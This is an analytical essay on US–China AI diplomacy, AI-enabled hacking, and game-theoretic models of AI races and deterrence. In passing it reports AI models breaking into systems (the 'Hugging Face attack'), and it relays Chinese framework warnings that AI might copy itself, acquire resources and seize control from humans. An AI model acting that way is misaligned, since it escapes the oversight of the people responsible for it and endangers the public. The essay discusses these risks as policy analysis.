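Countries run much of the same software, so a flaw that an AI model finds in a foreign bank's computers may also exist in banks in the country that built the model. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company would not release the model to the public. Instead, it let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing, which has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries.

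None of them is Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. A company or government can therefore give protection from AI-enabled hacking to friends and withhold it from rivals. Some of that protection will still reach rivals, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

Cyberattacks using AI are the only one of the three risks already doing harm on a large scale. According to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that such attacks had risen markedly since September. It considered them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. So although the harm is widespread, many organisations can protect themselves from it at a reasonable price.

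Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC in November that American companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using for cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Unlike building a sea wall, which does not make climate change worse, building stronger AI faster to protect against hackers may add to the danger of losing control of AI.

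### Whether the American–Chinese talks took place

President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander regard the announcement of Mythos, five weeks before the summit, as the turning point that revived interest in such talks.

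It was then unclear for months whether the dialogue would happen. In September the Center for American Progress expected Bessent to lead the American side at a meeting later that month, but noted a report that no meeting would take place.

Chinese and American officials discussed AI on 20 September, during trade negotiations in New York, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms. Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and the two sides left American controls on chip exports out of it (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had agreed to the emergency hotline Bessent had described. The spokesman would not confirm it and suggested asking the responsible department, according to *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制*, from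 the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. The White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which used Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), described the same arrangement. Both governments promised a "next" session by or in November, which suggests that they counted the New York exchange as the first.

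It is less clear whether the November session took place. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but neither it nor AsiaOne describes a dedicated session. So officials held at least one exchange on AI, as part of trade talks, and a second may have taken place only as part of the leaders' summit.

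The governments have not said publicly what kind of incident would require an alert, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's worry, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, China might retaliate. Even a small loss of control could then seriously harm the builder, which gives both governments a selfish reason to want a working channel.

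### What American officials say

Trump opposes new limits. Before meeting Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Around the same time, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 8 September Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. His remark fits both games in the table above, since in each a state does best to build if it expects its rival to build. To tell which game applies, we would need to know what the United States would do if China held back. The Center for American Progress also thinks Chinese cooperation might or might not change the American position.

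By November Bessent was speaking of "shared risks". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. After the Shenzhen summit he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

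That agreement resembles one from 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that each side thought this sensible for its own reasons, whatever the other did. In the earlier model, this is like a cut that benefits a state even if no other state makes one. Such promises are worth having, but we can learn little from them about what either government would give up to avoid a common disaster.

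### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials wrote about loss of control well before this year's incidents. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

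When China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization this year, Xi called for AI to be "always under human control", and he repeated the point in Washington and Shenzhen. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab warns that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many senses, so the two governments could sign a statement about it while worrying about different things.

These texts also do not specify where the harm would fall. The Center for American Progress reasons that an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, which its leaders care about more than anything else. The think tank suspects these leaders worry most about an American company rushing out an unsafe model, because they believe they have Chinese companies under control. The guess is plausible, but the think tank cites no internal Chinese document to support it.

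If the guess is right, stronger evidence of China's exposure would mainly make Beijing want *American* restraint. A post from the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers read as China's conditions for the September talks, is consistent with this. In it, CCTV asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. It also wanted the United States to show that any rules bound its own companies before asking China to restrict its models, and it singled out Anthropic.

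Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, thinks one of the best ways to influence China is to show it honestly what American researchers are seeing. She calls the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of AI could look like. Her approach would directly test whether evidence about exposure changes what states want. But Chinese officials could study the attack carefully and conclude that the problem is confined to American companies.

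### What researchers say to each other

Researchers in unofficial meetings have said much more bluntly that every state is exposed to AI risks. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice jointly warned that loss of control over AI or malicious use of it could be catastrophic for all humanity.

In April 2026 Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three Americans from policy organisations, two of them former government officials, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing arguing that loss of control of AI is a danger neither country can manage alone. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they say they found a basis for structured talks. They met researchers, people from industry and some officials, but they don't say what the officials told them. People who agree to discuss loss of control are also more likely than most to be worried about it already.

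The Center for American Progress proposes that the United States and China both publish their research on keeping AI under control. It argues that this might benefit the United States even if China published nothing, because an uncontrollable Chinese model would endanger Americans too. This reasoning is sound if the harm would cross borders. But some safety methods also make a model more useful, so a government would have to decide which ones it was willing to share.

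### Declarations without the main builders

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

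Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Burnham's office says Britain will use its 2027 leadership of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

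The United States and China are the pivotal states, and neither has joined the declarations so far. In this, the declarations somewhat resemble the treaty banning nuclear weapons, whose supporters had none to give up. The Paris Call differs in that some of the companies that build the most advanced models signed it.

Public opinion doesn't obviously explain which governments talk most about controlling AI. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard analysed a 2019 poll covering 142 countries in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (2020). In that poll, 47% of North Americans expected AI to be mostly harmful over the next 20 years, compared with 9% of people in China. Yet Xi keeps calling for human control, while Trump resists guardrails. The poll is old and covered AI in general, so it can't show whether people expected a catastrophe to reach their own country.

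### Whether the incidents changed any government's mind

The strongest argument that the break-ins influenced the two governments is based on what they chose to discuss. In May, Bessent talked about keeping models away from non-state groups. In September, after the companies had disclosed the break-ins, he proposed alerts about serious incidents involving either country's own models. The Center for American Progress thinks the shock helped to persuade leaders on both sides to engage. Several US state attorneys general reacted more directly by opening investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

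However, some officials in Washington were worried before the incidents. Kelly and colleagues mention an April *Wall Street Journal* profile describing a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. An alert channel also requires almost no sacrifice. Trump agreed to it while still resisting guardrails, much as a state in the earlier model makes its cheapest cuts and then stops.

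The most expensive American measure came on 12 June, before the companies disclosed the break-ins, when the government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public for weeks. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but still limits the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. It was evidently willing to impose costs on an American company, but its purpose was to keep a powerful tool out of foreign hands, which is closer to shielding than to restraint.

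When Reagan's economists came to support the ozone treaty, they had an estimate of how many Americans would die without it. Bessent and Xi have both spoken of risks from AI, but the American and Chinese statements described here include no estimate of what losing control of AI would do to the speaker's own country.

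## AI risks that some states expect to escape or profit from

American officials talk more readily about losing to China than about losing control of AI. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites this proposal as a sign that the case for racing is gaining influence.

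When one state defeats another, the winner profits from the loser's harm. Evidence that defeat would be terrible therefore makes a state more eager to win, whereas evidence that everyone would be harmed is supposed to make it hold back.

### Who would lose and who would gain

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military defeat. In the milder one, a state uses AI to cripple a rival's infrastructure or build far better drones, but still has to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. In the worse one, which the paper calls a strategic monopoly, AI finds the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoots down whatever missiles survive an attack. China and Russia have the most to lose if the United States gets such a monopoly, and the United States has the most to lose if China does.

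Economic power could shift in a similar way. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to depend more on a country's stock of advanced AI chips and less on its population, because AI agents could do the work of skilled people. This would benefit the United States, which already restricts chip exports to China. It would presumably hurt India, which has many workers and few chips.

Job losses could reach most countries, but the profits would go mainly to the few whose companies own the models and chips. A government that can tax those companies can support people who lose their jobs, while one whose businesses rent AI from abroad will find this harder. The White House plan predicted that AI would complement Americans' work instead of replacing it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat rapid automation as a threat to political stability that each government should manage at home. A government that thinks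 it can manage that threat at home has little reason to ask other countries to slow down.

Winning the race could also leave most of a state's citizens worse off. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one company or a few officials, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. The people who decide whether to race might be among those who gain.

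Poorer countries have reason to fear getting too little AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions, one proposed by the United States and one by China, that called for helping developing countries gain from the technology. The American limits on Mythos 5 shut these countries out of one of the strongest models, though they can still download Chinese ones. A country without an advanced model of its own may see a slowdown mainly as a burden, as developing countries saw limits on CFCs, and may want money or access in return for supporting it.

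### When the prize outweighs the danger

A state may want to win the race and also fear a disaster that would hit everyone. Let *G* be what winning is worth to it, compared with losing, and *q* the amount by which racing raises its chance of winning. Let *D* be what the disaster would cost that state, and *r* the amount by which its racing makes the disaster more likely. If it cares only about itself, it races when

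qG > rD

Suppose racing raises a state's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, the prize is worth 100 to it, and racing makes a disaster 5 percentage points more likely. By racing, the state expects to gain 50 and to lose 5% of the harm it would suffer in a disaster. It would hold back only if that harm were greater than 1,000, ten times the value of the prize.

| Rise in the chance of disaster (r) | Cost to the state above which it holds back |
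|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 5,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 20 percentage points | 250 |
| 50 percentage points | 100 |

Evidence about who would suffer changes only D. A government that expected to lose 400 in a disaster, because it thought most of the damage would fall abroad, might learn that it would lose 4,000. It would then hold back if it put r at 5 points, but go on racing if it put r at 1 point. Two governments can therefore agree that a disaster would ruin them both and still make opposite choices because their estimates of r differ.

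The state's choice also depends on how much difference its own restraint would make. If it expects a rival to build an equally dangerous system anyway, r may be close to zero, and then no disaster would be bad enough to make it hold back. Fear of the rival raises G, because winning also spares the state the harm it would expect from coming second.

### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of a race to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than ending in disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance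 of disaster.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. Losing is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1, and a team doesn't mind who wins when it is 0.

When none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The table uses the model's formulas with μ set to 1.

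| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows the capabilities | Chance if everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In the model, all the teams know that a disaster would hit them equally, but they still run large risks. They run smaller ones when they dislike each other less, because they then have less to gain by coming first. The risk also always falls as μ rises, meaning that success depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

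The earlier result that information about rivals makes an AI race more dangerous does not always hold. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut more corners on safety when they learn they are close. Whether information makes the race more dangerous overall depends on which effect is larger, and either can be.

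The 2013 model has no separate variable for how bad a disaster would be. Its "enmity" variable measures only where losing falls between success and disaster, so a government that would much rather lose than suffer a disaster has low enmity in the model, however much it dislikes its rival.

### Putting a cost on the disaster

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or "pause". If a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of disaster. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. A safe win is worth 1, and in a disaster both states lose *C*, a separate quantity that can be any size.

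When two equal rivals compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and there is fairly little uncertainty about who will win, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Under the formulas in the paper's appendix, a state prefers to pause alongside its rival once C is above about 1.6, and to pause even if its rival races once C is above about 8.9. Between those values, the states are in an assurance game. Below about 1.6, each races whatever the other does.

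These thresholds are much lower than the ten prizes in the example above, mainly because racing is assumed to be more dangerous. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the lower threshold would rise to about 2.9, even though racing would then also give a smaller speed advantage.

A joint pause is harder to achieve when one state is ahead, because the laggard has more to gain from taking risks, even if a disaster would harm both states equally. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning whether both race or both pause, and a disaster would do 2 units of harm to each state. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. The laggard would pause only if a disaster did it more than about 3.6 units of harm.

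Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. If the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, equal rivals will pause together once C exceeds about 0.8.

The model overstates the appeal of a moratorium in one respect. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence, so a "pause" is really slow and careful development. An agreement never to build the technology would give neither state that benefit.

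Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe C is high. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. These are good evidence of concern but not of willingness to give up the prize. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### Why a shared disaster might not deter anyone

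*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea that universal harm restrains states. Tan asks what a state does late in the AGI race, when it expects its rival to deploy AGI unless it deploys first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are competing to deploy AGI, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Deploying it costs 10 and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that hits both states equally.

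| Cost of the disaster to each state | This state deploys first | Its rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 0 |

Going first is 70 better than going second in both rows. The disaster is equally likely and harmful whoever deploys AGI, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In some cases, a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the disaster gets worse.

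He argues that deterrence between nuclear powers works differently, because a nuclear power that waits can expect to survive. Only the attacker decides whether to take the risk, so the worse a war would be, the more reason it has not to attack.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on ignoring the last column. Both states would prefer that neither deployed, and the worse the disaster, the stronger that preference. If a state thought its rival would wait, it would compare −130 with 0 and wait too. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will not stop, which amounts to setting r at zero. He acknowledges that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the choice before the race begins, stable cooperation is possible when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

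Tan's assumption may still be realistic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could match the leading American and Chinese companies. But a government that believes somebody will build a dangerous system anyway has the same reason to ignore the danger as a player in Tan's model does.

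A universal harm can even encourage racing. If each state thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's, it will see going first as safer. In the example, suppose a state still gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's only 70%. The advantage of going first then rises from 70 to 170 when the harm from a disaster is set at 1,000, and to 1,070 when it is set at 10,000. Tan calls the extra amount a "saviour premium" and notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their work this way.

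By contrast, when a danger threatens only reckless states, each state has a clear reason to be careful, because that is enough to avoid the danger. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race like this, where a developer who skips safety precautions may lose its own gains while its rivals continue. Tan would recreate this incentive by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. That might work on companies, but nobody could make the United States or China pay.

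His other remedy, sharing the prize, is more promising between states. In the example, no state gains by going first if the second is sure to get about 44% of the benefits. But a state would have to trust the winner to share, and the fear is that the winner would no longer need to keep its promises.

### Races that can slow down

In two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, competitors can watch each other and respond. The players are companies, though both papers suggest the results may also apply to the United States and China. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

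*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two rival companies, neither of which can start again once it stops. When another year's work would raise a company's profits by 8% and carry a 5% chance of disaster, it keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the danger outweighs the gain, each company would rather stop, provided the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop, because each knows the other will follow.

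The companies may race until disaster strikes if the news reaches them slowly, or if each suspects that the other would never stop. That is the only possible outcome when trust is low, but with moderate trust they may also stop at once. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because a company that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and resume AI development while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger until the most advanced AI gets ahead of that research. Suppose that racing together would raise each company's profits by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 5%. Both companies are better off keeping pace once racing carries the equivalent of a constant 5% annual chance of disaster. That alone does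 not ensure that both will keep pace.

They find that companies always race when the danger is low, and that only keeping pace lasts when it is high. At levels of danger in between, either pattern can last. Hiding new models until release makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

In all these models, the disaster harms every competitor equally, so the differences in results come from how likely it is, how much there is to gain and how well competitors can observe each other. But the results all follow from assumed payoffs, so they don't show which payoffs officials in Washington and Beijing have in mind.

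### A problem of trust or a fight over a monopoly

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are in an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They grant the two assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence, which are that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states mainly want to survive. They argue that these assumptions make racing reckless.

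If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. An AI that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower America's if it escaped control. America would need very rapid progress to gain such a lead before China caught up, and rapid progress leaves the least time to make the system safe.

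In one illustration, two states each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so inspectors would not need to catch every violation. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to one in two.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how the argument can fail. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that waiting carries a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. A state that thinks this way will build, even though it accepts that losing control would kill its own people. It would wait only if it could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, and Katzke and Futerman want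 inspections to achieve this.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from much the same fear but conclude that states should be ready to sabotage any project that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by physically attacking data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They argue that a rival's AI project threatens a state's survival whether it fails or succeeds, since the rival may lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

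In the racing condition, the threat of sabotage lowers q, because it makes a state that races less likely to finish. This holds even if the racing state doesn't believe it could lose control of its AI, so in theory the threat is more robust than an appeal to shared danger. It also turns an unevenly borne harm into a source of restraint, because the state that expects to lose has a strong reason to interfere.

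The weak point of this kind of deterrence is whether states could interfere with a rival's AI projects without starting a war. Katzke and Futerman list an attack on data centres as one of the dangers of a race, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such an attack offers protection. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how far each response would go, making data centres more open to inspection, and building them far from cities. In March 2025 they wrote that the AI superpowers already deterred each other in this way. American companies have since built much stronger models, so either nobody has yet come close enough to a monopoly to provoke an attack, or the threat doesn't deter them.

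Both arguments assume that winning would be decisive, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges. If a state that comes second can catch up within a year or two, G is much smaller, and states have less reason to race or to bomb the leader.

### Protection for the prepared

Shielding a state from a disaster lowers D, the amount it would lose if the disaster happened. In the racing example, a state that would lose 1,500 holds back, but it races if better defences halve that loss to 750. Its racing makes the disaster more likely, and a country without those defences would still lose 1,500.

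Companies are already deciding who gets protection first. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The previous month, AI companies had signed a letter urging people to use the "defenders' window", the period when AI can help repair old weaknesses before attackers exploit them (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). The window is most useful to organisations with access to the best models and enough engineers to install the repairs.

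### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect anyone who uses those methods, in any country. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

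They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had advised operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These standards were designed to resist quantum computers, and the weaknesses do not affect them because they rest on different mathematics. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agencies in Britain and Australia and eight technology companies joined the call for a faster switch.

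Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Organisations that can move this fast will be safer than those with old equipment or few specialists, which probably include many in poorer countries. So a weakness that at first exposed almost everyone may end up harming mainly those who were slow to switch.

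Switching to post-quantum encryption now can't protect messages that adversaries have already copied. The NSA warned that they are already collecting encrypted information to read later, in a notice reproduced by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The new standards may also have flaws. Separate research by Anthropic has raised theoretical questions about post-quantum encryption, though it does not threaten current systems (Dille and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change encryption methods quickly matters more than faith in any one of them.

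Governments and companies responded quickly to a danger that threatened them too, but mostly by protecting themselves. The two companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. They are continuing the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. In effect, they think r is close to zero. That estimate is more plausible for a flaw that has always existed, and that another laboratory could find, than for a disaster that only a new and more powerful system could cause.

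The early warning might also have given the US government an advantage over other countries. If it knows which methods are weak, it could try to read foreign secrets as well as protect its own. Nothing in the public statements indicates that it has done so. Urging people to switch also makes such spying harder, because the new standards are public and a Chinese bank can adopt them too.
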